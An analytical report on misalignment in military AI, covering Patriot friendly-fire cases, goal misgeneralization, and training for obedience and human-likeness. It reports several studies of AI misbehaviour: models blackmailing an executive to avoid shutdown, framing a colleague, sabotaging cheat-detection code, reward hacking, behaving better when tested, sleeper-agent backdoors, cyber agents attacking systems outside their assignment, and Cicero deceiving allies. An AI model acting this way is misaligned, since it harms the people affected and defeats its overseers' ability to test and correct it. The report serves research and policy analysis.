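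The Tornado also failed to identify itself. Military aircraft carry IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers radio queries from their own side. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, although it seemed to the crew to be working. The battery's rules of engagement should have caught the mistake, but the defence minister Ivor Caplin told the British Parliament that the rules were not robust enough (Hansard, 2004).

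The British board listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without its usual links to other units and so had less information with which to check its own radar. The software's autonomy is a separate issue. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded in its summary that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets.

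The panel also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Such trust makes more sense in a heavy missile attack than when most aircraft overhead are friendly. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 200 for a missile. If 100 missiles and 1,000 friendly aircraft pass overhead, 100 of its 105 alarms are correct. If only one missile comes among the same 1,000 aircraft, five of its six alarms are false. A crew that trusts the software as much in the second case as in the first will mostly shoot at its own side.

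The US investigation found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, which points to a problem with the procedures. The crew could have held fire, so it had a veto in the terms of the off-switch game, but it lacked the independent information that makes a veto valuable. If an operator approves whatever the software recommends, asking the operator is worth −2 in the strike example, the same as striking without asking.

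The Army already knew about some of these problems with the Patriot system. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that acknowledged too few aircraft had been positively identified in past exercises and recommended running the system manually. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* quotes the Defense Science Board as saying that the poor performance of identification friend or foe (IFF) was "not exactly a surprise".

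CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) treats the Patriot shootings as reliability failures, which it distinguishes from cases in which a system has the wrong goal. More skill would have fixed the failure, which also suggests that the Patriot did not have a goal of destroying allied aircraft. A Patriot that identified aircraft better would have spared the Tornado, but if it had been built or trained to hunt allied aircraft, better identification would have helped it find them.

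The classification criteria are a partial exception, because people wrote them and the software applied them as written. The mistake was in the specification, which defined a threat too broadly, so a faster computer running the same criteria would not have prevented it. But correcting it meant narrowing the definition, and there was no sign that the system worked around corrections, as Hamilton's imaginary drone did.

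A more cautious air defence is also more likely to let a missile through. According to CNAS, a timing error in 1991 stopped a Patriot battery from engaging an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The cause was a software fault, not caution, but it shows what can happen when a defence doesn't fire. To shoot down fewer friendly aircraft without letting more missiles through, designers have to improve identification, because changing the firing threshold reduces one risk by increasing the other.

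### Payne's rules for warbots

Kenneth Payne, who later ran the simulated nuclear crises, proposed three rules for machines that fight in his book *I, Warbot* (2021). A warbot should kill only the people its user wants it to kill, and as humanely as possible. It should understand the user's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. And it should protect the humans on the user's side, sacrificing itself if necessary, but not at the expense of the mission.

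The last rule reverses the ranking in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans above obeying orders. Payne's ranking is closer to how armies work. A robot that put its soldiers' safety above everything else would never let them leave the barracks, much as the supply-road planner kept every lorry at the depot.

A strict mission-first ranking has the opposite fault. Suppose one plan succeeds with probability 0.91 and kills 40 of the army's own soldiers, while another succeeds with probability 0.90 and kills two. A machine that considers losses only when two plans are equally likely to succeed chooses the first. Most commanders would choose the second, and would accept the 38 extra deaths only for a much larger gain. Payne's second rule could correct this if the machine understood what its user intended, but the machine would then be choosing mostly by that understanding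 rather than by the ranking.

The rules also don't specify who the user is. A platoon leader, a general and a defence minister may all consider the machine theirs but want it to protect different people. None of the rules specifically covers an order to stop, although a machine that understood its user's intentions would presumably obey one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of decision problems, no single reward function can meet all five conditions in a standard definition of corrigibility, which roughly means accepting correction and shutdown. It therefore proposes several rewards ranked in a fixed order, with safety ahead of the task. Under that scheme, a military AI would consider its mission only when choosing among actions that left its off switch working. This would not put soldiers' safety first, because the army could still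 order its people into danger and the machine would still help them.

### Survival and deterrence

A machine that is indifferent to its own destruction can sacrifice itself to protect its soldiers, but some writers worry about how that indifference would affect relations between states. Deterrence works by threatening an opponent with a loss it wants to avoid. The Strategist's *The danger of AI in war* (2024) argues that people's desire to survive makes diplomacy possible, and that AI has no such instinct. If so, threatening to destroy a machine might do nothing to restrain it.

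Machines under human command weaken deterrence less than the argument suggests, because threats are aimed at the people who give the orders. A government that loses 500 drones still cares about its cities and its own survival. Deterrence would suffer more if the government handed the decision to a military agent whose score didn't count the loss of either. That agent would respond to a threat only if the threat changed its chance of victory.

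A military AI might take a threat to itself seriously in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot indifferent between life and death has to avoid destruction if destruction would keep it from its goal. If only one agent can finish a mission, it therefore has a reason to survive and to resist being switched off. If a thousand copies can finish the mission, losing one matters very little. An enemy could try to deter such a force by threatening the whole mission, but threatening individual machines would be useless.

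Replacing soldiers with machines can weaken deterrence even if the machines make no decisions. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained that the few thousand American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have held the city. They helped deter a Soviet attack because it would have killed them, and the United States could hardly have ignored their deaths. A garrison of robots would give an attacker much less reason to expect a wider war.

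Indifference to survival could strengthen deterrence, because a threat to retaliate is more believable if the machine that carries it out will not hold back for fear of the consequences. But the machine would not hold back after a false alarm either, when the state that built it would want to be able to call it off.

The Strategist also links the missing survival instinct to wargames in which language models escalated more readily than people. But a missing instinct can't explain why GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons varied so much from task to task, since the instinct would have been missing in every task.

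## Goals that training produces unintentionally

A system can also learn the wrong goal when its score rewards the right one. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach the coin, giving it 10 points for doing so and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

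During training, getting the coin and going right earned the same points in every level, so the score didn't reinforce one goal more than the other. The goal an agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that rely on simpler features or bring rewards more often. To find out what this agent was heading for, they built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time, so reaching the wall wasn't its goal either.

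In another of their games, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an extra key always helped. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. A military agent could come to value ammunition or radar coverage in the same way, and keep acquiring more after it had enough.

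A success rate alone can make an agent with an unintended goal look partly successful. The trained agent in *CoinRun* (2023) got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a program that just moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.5 per cent, because it sometimes ran into the coin on the way.

Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels. The levels' layouts had varied a great deal from the start, but this didn't help. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of each level could then find them anywhere in a level.

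### A planner that has never seen success widen a war

Suppose a planner earns 10 points for each objective its side takes and loses 200 if the war spreads to another country. It trains on 5,000 simulated conflicts, all against isolated opponents, and no successful attack ever widens the war. A planner that aims only to take objectives therefore earns the same points throughout training as one that aims to take them without widening the war.

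The state then uses the planner against an enemy that has a nuclear-armed ally.

| Plan | Objectives taken | Chance that the war widens | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike deep inside enemy territory | 8 | 0.30 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Advance along the border | 6 | 0.02 | 60 − 4 = 56 |

A planner that had learned the intended goal would advance along the border, while one that had learned to take objectives would strike deep into enemy territory. The scoring rules rank these two plans correctly, so an officer reading the rules would find nothing wrong with them.

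Some planners score each plan at the time of use. Such a planner could have the right goal and still recommend the deep strike if it had learned from the same 5,000 conflicts that the chance of a wider war is zero. The error would be in its forecast, which better data could correct.

The planner could also learn something false from its training data. Suppose some of the simulated wars widened, but only after the planner's side lost battles and called in its allies. The planner could then learn that winning quickly prevents escalation, and it would attack harder as the danger of a wider war grew.

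The remedy from CoinRun would be to add training conflicts in which a successful attack widens the war. The same two per cent share would be only 100 of 5,000 conflicts, but it might not be enough here. History provides few such examples, so designers would have to invent the rest. They would need to decide which attacks provoke whom, and the planner would learn their assumptions about escalation, including any mistakes.

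A language model will have read about escalation in real crises, but that doesn't guarantee restraint, as Payne's nuclear games showed.

Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure whether a system has a wrong goal or lacks the ability to perform its task. They compare how likely the recorded behaviour would be from a system pursuing a goal with how likely it would be from a simple mechanism with no goal. On a small grid, their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent that went straight to the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and about 0.07 for one that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments, so it couldn't yet settle a case like Colijn and Podar's drone that follows aid convoys.

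### When cheating spreads

Training can also turn a narrow fault into a broad one. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, examines whether a language model that learns to cheat on its training tasks also starts to misbehave elsewhere. The researchers told a model about several ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before the tests can check anything. They did this either in its prompt or through invented articles added to its training text. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where these tricks earned the reward. Afterwards, they gave it six evaluations unrelated to passing tests.

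The model that had learned to cheat also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. Standard safety training made the model behave well on prompts like those used in that training, but it remained misaligned on other tasks, according to CNAS, a Washington think tank.

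Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. The model still cheated, but the misconduct largely stopped spreading to other behavior. According to CNAS, this happened because the model no longer learned to treat its own behavior as rule-breaking, so it had no general habit of breaking rules to carry over.

Results outside Anthropic are mixed. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though the prompt also asked them not to. Average misconduct across the evaluations was between 4 and 6.4 per cent in the worst runs, and the largest model hardly changed.

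Most of the increase came from an evaluation in which a trading assistant could get its firm to expand its use of AI by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. When the smallest model learned the tricks from invented articles, it framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials after one training run and 39 per cent after another. There is no agreed explanation for the two largest gaps in these results, which are between models and between runs of the same model.

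In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. Misconduct rose only in runs in which the model learned to cheat, and telling the model that cheating was acceptable prevented the rise. Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from telling the model this. In five of six comparisons in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two OpenAI models also behaved worse after training on reward hacking.

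Learning to cheat does seem to make some models behave badly in other ways, but nobody can yet predict which models. Jose and Stastny suspect that a model learns to link cheating with bad character from the text it reads early in training. If so, the risk mainly concerns language models. A StarCraft agent that drives tanks over impassable ground has no concept of cheating that could affect its other behaviour, but a language model that learned the same trick in a campaign simulator might start to misbehave elsewhere.

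AI developers still have to deal with agents that cheat in training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes agents that downloaded an existing software fix instead of working it out themselves. Xiaomi's developers had a separate agent search the training tasks for loopholes, and closed them until it could find no more. A defence contractor could check a campaign simulator in the same way, but the search would miss any loophole that only a more capable agent could find.

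### Is military work more dangerous?

*Off Target*, published by CNAS in March 2026, argues that misalignment, in which a system pursues unintended objectives, may be more likely in national security work than elsewhere. The evidence for its reasons varies, and CNAS says there has been only limited research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave.

The best-supported reason is that war creates unfamiliar conditions, in which a wrong goal is more likely to affect a system's behavior. CoinRun is direct evidence that this can happen, though only in a game. Some language models also changed their decisions when Touchent translated the nuclear game's prompt into Japanese, which shouldn't have mattered. This shows that some models are sensitive to their surroundings, but not that they have learned a wrong goal. It is unknown how often war would expose a wrong goal in a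 fielded system.

CNAS adds that adversaries will try to disrupt AI systems. An enemy who understood the CoinRun agent could exploit its wrong goal by putting the coin on the left. Dabholkar and colleagues found that noise injected by an adversary badly degraded their StarCraft agents, which is direct evidence that interference can make a military agent fail. But those agents became less competent; they did not competently pursue a wrong goal. That enemies could find and exploit wrong goals is therefore a reasonable inference. It is strongest for commercial language models like those on GenAI.mil, because an enemy can buy access to a similar model and experiment on it for months.

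Models are trained on a great deal of fiction in which military AI turns on its operators, and Hamilton's drone story has added another example. CNAS suggests that a model working for a defence ministry might behave more like the machines in those stories.

Work by Jose and Stastny gives this some indirect support. They trained a model on about 19,000 invented documents that described models that cheat as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. After the model learned to cheat, it gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone, so text can influence what a model learns from later training.

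But its influence is hard to predict. The researchers also wrote about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning, but after it learned to cheat it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. A ministry that tried to counteract the killer-robot stories with reassuring ones might get a model that repeated the reassurance and still behaved badly. The researchers' documents made up half of the text in their stage of training, a much larger share than science fiction makes up in ordinary training data. None of these experiments used stories about military AI.

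CNAS's remaining reason is that developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and force. An AI planner may have to hide an attack from the enemy while reporting it accurately to its own headquarters. CNAS considers it much harder to train a model whose correct behaviour depends on who has authorised what. This problem was also part of the 2026 contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

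The task seems clearly harder, but the evidence that training for it would produce wrong goals is only indirect. Jose and Stastny cite work by Khursheed and colleagues on how training models only to be helpful can lead to broader misalignment. A military customer that wanted fewer refusals might ask for similar training. On the other hand, if telling a model that cheating is acceptable can stop misconduct from spreading, then telling it that deceiving the enemy is authorised might keep it from also deceiving headquarters. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same deceptions and telling only one copy that the deceptions were authorised.

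### Blackmail in an invented office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, put models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, emails showed that an executive intended to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the model could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

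Critics said much the same about the whole study, because it is hard to imagine a real office in which so many clues point towards blackmail at once. CNAS accepts the criticism and notes that misconduct has been less severe in actual use than in experiments. But it argues that a failure in a contrived scenario still limits how confident anyone can be about an AI's behaviour in other situations.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 test environments for *Propensity Inference*, most of them set in offices. Their first versions typically produced no misconduct, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared, a practice they think is common in the field. This is acceptable for showing that a safeguard can fail, but it can mislead researchers about the cause of the misconduct.

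Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs, whatever the scenario. Researchers write 20 versions of a threat to shut it down and run each version 20 times. At least one version will probably produce three or more cases of misbehaviour by chance, a rate of at least 15 per cent. If the researchers keep that version and rerun it 20 times without the threat, they will see one case on average. The threat will seem to have at least tripled the rate of misbehaviour, although it had no effect.

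To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues developed their scenarios using randomly chosen models and random combinations of conditions. They then collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models, varying 12 features. Six of these would matter to a system calculating how to get its way, such as a threat to replace it or a chance that misconduct would succeed. The other six were features such as the date or irrelevant text. The two groups explained the misconduct about equally well, so the models behaved only partly like calculating agents. More capable models were not clearly more calculating, although some evidence suggested that they reacted more strongly when their goal conflicted with what people wanted.

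The features with the largest effects included a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and people's wishes, and instructions about acting independently. A military agent could easily face all of these at once, for example when it has orders to destroy an air-defence site and an officer tells it to stop. Explicit instructions not to act in ways people would disapprove of also had a large effect. Researchers could use the same method to test CNAS's argument by also varying the setting, placing the same task in a company in half the runs and in an army in the other half. No study published since March appears to have made that comparison.

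The objection that the scenarios are contrived is also weaker in war. An ordinary company is unlikely to come across the exact set of emails that leads a model to blackmail someone, but an enemy with access to a headquarters' messages could write them.

### Behaviour under test

All these results depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test over 80 per cent of the time in some of Anthropic's evaluations, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the internal features linked to that suspicion, the model misbehaved more.

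A standard rule of thumb shows how much this weakens a good test result. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below 3/n. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3 per cent. But suppose that the model recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the others are informative, so the limit becomes

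3 / (n(1 − r)).

If the model recognises 80 per cent of the tests, the limit on its failure rate rises to 1.5 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent, the limit is 6 per cent, twenty times the original figure. A model that recognises every test could have any failure rate. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about war. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader deciding whether to start a war to change another government's policy. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of the runs began with an added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values."

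That sentence lowered the models' average willingness to start the war from 20.72 to 7.29 on a scale of 0 to 100. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.83 to 0.06. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12. This shift happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase on average.

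Chupilkin says the experiment doesn't establish that the models were faking. They may have read the sentence as an instruction to apply human values, in which case a commander could use a similar sentence to make a planner more cautious. But an army that told a planner what a test was for would get a misleading picture of how it weighs casualties against victory. An enemy who could slip such a sentence into a planner's data might also make it hesitate during a real operation.

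Armies train with exercises that look as much like war as possible, which creates another difficulty. An AI planner that can't distinguish exercises from war might behave the same way in both, which is what testers want. But it might also treat a real war as an exercise and recommend actions that it would otherwise avoid because people could die.

Further safety training may not solve the problem. CNAS describes Anthropic experiments with "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived later safety training. The experiments show that tests can miss such behaviour, but not that ordinary training creates it, because the researchers planted it. CNAS therefore recommends that buyers test the finished model and also find out how it was trained.

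### Cyber agents outside their assignments

AI agents went beyond their assignments in two evaluations in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that investigated the attack, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

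Both cases show that a cyber agent with a narrow goal may try to use systems outside its assignment to reach that goal, though neither was a military deployment and the Institute's attacks affected only simulated targets. If METR is right, attention to the test led the agents in the Hugging Face attack into misconduct, whereas the usual worry is that agents behave better when they know they are being tested.

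It isn't clear whether these agents had learned a wrong goal or were using unacceptable means to pursue the goal they had been given. The immediate danger for a military operator is similar in either case. An agent ordered to disable one command network might break into a hospital's computers, or an ally's, if that was the quickest way to reach that network.

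## Limits and commands that tie a system to its makers' intent

A commander has several ways to try to keep a cyber agent out of a hospital's computers. Developers can train the agent to follow an order to stay out, or to act much as human operators would. Engineers can cut its connections to every network except the target. Testers can look for such break-ins before anyone relies on the agent. Each method has gaps, so an armed force would normally combine them.

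### Training an agent to obey commands

The designers of TigerClaw's score had to guess how many points to deduct for a lost unit. In constrained training, designers instead set a target for how often the agent must carry out a command, and the training program raises or lowers the weight on obedience until the agent meets it.

*Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) tests this in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which each side gathers resources, builds barracks and fights. The team includes researchers from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the Dutch Faculty of Military Sciences. Their system has a strategist that chooses commands and an executor that moves the units. Four of the 16 commands apply at any time, one each for the economy, the types of unit to build,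 the army's posture and the workers.

Software can calculate whether each command has succeeded. HEAVY succeeds if the executor produces at least three new military units before a deadline and at least 75 per cent of them are heavy. OFFENSE succeeds if the army is in an attacking position, with most of its units near enemy targets, for at least half of the measured time.

The executor's training problem is to maximise

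J_game subject to ρ_c ≥ 0.8 for every command c.

J_game is the expected reward from the game, mostly for winning, with smaller amounts for actions such as harvesting, building and attacking. ρ_c is the share of completed attempts at command c that succeed. To enforce the targets, the team gave each command a multiplier λ_c, which works like a price on disobedience:

L = J_game + Σ λ_c (ρ_c − 0.8).

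After each round of training, the program changes the price by

0.01 × (0.8 − recent success rate),

within limits of 0.05 and 1. If a command succeeds 60 per cent of the time, its multiplier rises by 0.002 a round, or 0.2 over a hundred rounds without improvement. The executor then gains more by obeying. Once the success rate passes 80 per cent, the multiplier falls again and the executor can concentrate on winning. The designers never have to decide how many points an obeyed command is worth.

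Following commands didn't make the system play worse. The team compared it with an ordinary agent with a similar network, the same amount of training and the same training opponents. Against the two strongest opponents that neither had met in training, the ordinary agent's win rates were 0.55 and 0.01, and the system's were 0.97 and 0.34. Each figure comes from one training run and one map, so another run could look different. The strategist's choices during play contributed little, since the executor did about as well with one well-chosen set of commands for the whole game.

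The method has gaps as a safeguard. A target of 0.8 allows failure one time in five, which is reasonable for a building order in a game but not for an order to spare hospitals. Even at 0.99, an agent that operated near 500 hospitals would attack about five of them. Leenders and colleagues also added a rule for commands that the executor seems unable to learn. If a multiplier stays near its maximum for 100 updates and the success rate doesn't improve, the program drops the multiplier to its minimum until the success rate improves. This saves training time in a game, but if the command were a safety limit, the rule would reduce the pressure on the agent to obey when it had the most trouble obeying.

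An absolute ban needs a different tool, such as the mask in the MicroRTS executor, which removes illegal moves from the executor's options before it chooses. A military agent's mask could remove every hospital from its list of targets, so the agent could not attack one however large the reward. But a mask blocks only moves that software can recognise as forbidden in advance, so the agent could still bomb the substation that powers a hospital.

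### Commands that passed the check and changed nothing

At the end of training, all 16 success rates were between 0.75 and 1.00, so every command had met its target or come within 0.05 of it. The team then tested whether the commands caused the behaviour. They froze the executor and, in 134 games against three opponents, played to a suitable point mid-game, then issued either a reference set of commands or the same set with one command changed.

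| Command | Success rate in training | Measure | Reference | With the command | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (+1.00 to +1.68) |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | Heavy share of new units | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (+1.00 to +1.00) |
| RANGED | 0.80 | Ranged share of new units | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (+1.00 to +1.00) |
| OFFENSE | 0.79 | Army's position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to +0.006) |
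| HARASS | 0.79 | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to +0.023) |

HEAVY completely changed what the executor built, even though it had the lowest success rate of all 16 commands, while OFFENSE had a higher success rate but no measurable effect on where the army went.

Leenders and colleagues attribute this partly to when the strategist could issue commands. It could order OFFENSE only once an army existed, and by then the executor was often advancing anyway. In test positions with six units, the executor passed the OFFENSE test 8 times out of 8, but it advanced just as far under every other posture command. Against one opponent, where the team issued the command soon after the opening, it passed 0 times out of 8. Other commands, such as DEFENSE, described what the executor already did when it was simply trying to win. Commands that had no effect also won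 no extra games, so the strategist seldom chose them, and the training program had few results for correcting the multiplier. By the end, the multiplier for HARASS had fallen to 0.06, almost its minimum, as if the executor had fully learned the command.

The training program measured how often the behaviour followed the command. Whether the executor obeys depends on a difference:

effect of c = P(behaviour | c) − P(behaviour | another command, same situation).

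Suppose an army orders its drones to stay five kilometres from a border, and they do so in 98 per cent of exercises. If the exercises rarely put a target near the border, drones without the order might stay away just as often. The drones could still follow the first enemy that retreats across the border.

The team recommends estimating obedience from paired comparisons during training, rather than from success rates. This requires playing many situations twice, which is possible only in a simulator, and even there the pairs may not match. Against one opponent, all 40 pairs of games were identical until the team changed the command. Against the other two, which behaved partly at random, only 1 of 67 pairs matched.

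HEAVY and RANGED may have worked so well because the designers wired them directly to the decision. A separate part of the network used only the command to choose which military unit to produce, and the team trained it with the right answers. GROW had no such wiring and still changed the executor's behaviour, so direct wiring isn't essential. It is probably the safer choice where a command corresponds to a single decision, such as which weapon to load. "Attack" and "hold back" are much harder to wire in because they are spread over hundreds of small moves.

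A system that reliably follows commands also carries out the commander's mistakes. From the same position against one opponent, the executor won all 8 games when the team ordered light units and lost all 8 when the team ordered heavy ones, even though it carried out the losing order perfectly. The off-switch game shows why designers might want a machine to question such an order, but training an executor on its success rate at following orders does not reward it for doing so.

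### Staying close to what people do

Designers can penalise a system for departing from human behaviour instead of writing down commands. Meta did this in 2022 with Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. In the game, seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Earlier agents that learned only by playing against themselves did badly with people, because human allies didn't share their conventions.

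The researchers trained a model to predict human moves, using a collection of 125,261 online games. They then had the planner maximise

U = u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the agent's policy, a probability for each possible move, u(π) is its expected result, and τ is the predicted human policy. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all moves a of π(a) ln(π(a)/τ(a)). It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the agent favours moves that people avoid. λ sets how much weight the divergence gets.

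If we treat the value Q(a) of each move as fixed, the best policy chooses each move with a probability proportional to

τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people advance along the border 99 times out of 100 and strike deep into enemy territory once. Suppose also that the deep strike is worth 0.1 more than the advance, on a scale where outright victory is worth 1. The agent chooses the deep strike about 3 per cent of the time with λ at 0.1, and more than 99 per cent of the time with λ at 0.01. An assurance that a planner "stays close to human practice" therefore means very little without the value of λ.

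Experiments with an earlier version of the method showed the same trade-off. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a Diplomacy agent with λ at 0.1 predicted human moves as accurately as a model that only imitated people, and played much better. With λ at 0.001, it played at least as well as agents with no penalty, and its play was still closer to that of humans.

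The penalty helped Cicero win among people, but the researchers weakened it when Cicero chose its own moves. They set λ to 0.003, lower than the value used to predict other players, so that Cicero could depart from the usual human move when that move was poor. On the same scale, a move that people would make once in a thousand times had to be worth only 0.019 more than one they would make half the time. Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points over 40 games in an online league, compared with 12.4 per cent for its human opponents.

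The technique spread to other cooperative games. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used it to train Diplodocus, which plays a version of Diplomacy without messages. Two versions of Diplodocus had the best average scores among regular players in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Developers commonly use a similar penalty when they train language models on human feedback. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applied the technique to the card game Hanabi and named the need for large amounts of human data as its main limitation. A military planner would face the same limitation, because a defence ministry has no archive of 125,000 campaigns to train it on. The ministry could use staff exercises, but then the planner would stay close to how officers behave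 in exercises rather than in war.

Expert players' experience shows how much freedom the penalty left Diplodocus. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, recalls a game in which Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland, later fought its way back in, and finished in a very strong position. In another game, it played Italy against his Austria. It repeatedly supported his units to signal friendship, waited until he was a little exposed, and then launched what he calls "a crippling attack".

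As a further safeguard, the researchers tied Cicero's messages to the moves it intended to make, so it generally didn't lie about its plans. A separate filter removed messages that would worsen its expected result. When Cicero planned to attack an ally, the filter removed every honest message about the plan, so the ally heard nothing. In the next round, if Cicero was still working with a player it had annoyed, it would often apologise for not having seen the player's message in time. Players frequently accepted this excuse, which Zijlstra thinks Cicero learned from human games, where people often use it after a silence.

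The honesty rule therefore reduced one kind of deception but left room for another, which Cicero had learned from the people it was supposed to resemble. A planning agent trained on officers' reports could similarly learn to delay bad news the way officers do. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) is somewhat reassuring. It reports two dozen games between Cicero and people, in which Cicero consistently outplayed them but was poor at persuasion and deception, so it probably won mainly because of its moves.

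Applying the penalty one turn at a time leaves another gap, because a series of moves that each look fairly ordinary can lead to a position no person would have aimed for. Laidlaw and colleagues' proposed penalty also counts the situations a system ends up in, which should catch more of this drift, but neither version distinguishes brilliant departures from disastrous ones.

### Limits on place, time and target

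Weapons can also have limits that don't depend on what the system learned. In the United States, the Department of Defense sets these in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. More specifically, an autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask the operator before continuing.

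A loitering munition might be allowed to attack only air-defence radars, inside a square of ten kilometres by ten, for the next 30 minutes. It can check these limits with a clock, its position and a radar signal. An officer can look at a map beforehand and list most of what it might hit. If the limits fail, the munition still has only one warhead. The officer doesn't need to know what goal it learned in training, because even a munition with a wrong goal can do only limited damage within those limits.

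These limits have gaps too. If an enemy falsifies the satellite navigation signal, the munition may search the wrong square. A radar on the roof of a hospital meets all three conditions. The target description can be too broad, as the Patriot's was in 2003. The duty to ask depends on a working radio link, so when the link is jammed, only the duty to stop remains. A munition can usually stop by flying into empty ground, but an air-defence battery that stops may let a missile through.

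A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer apply.

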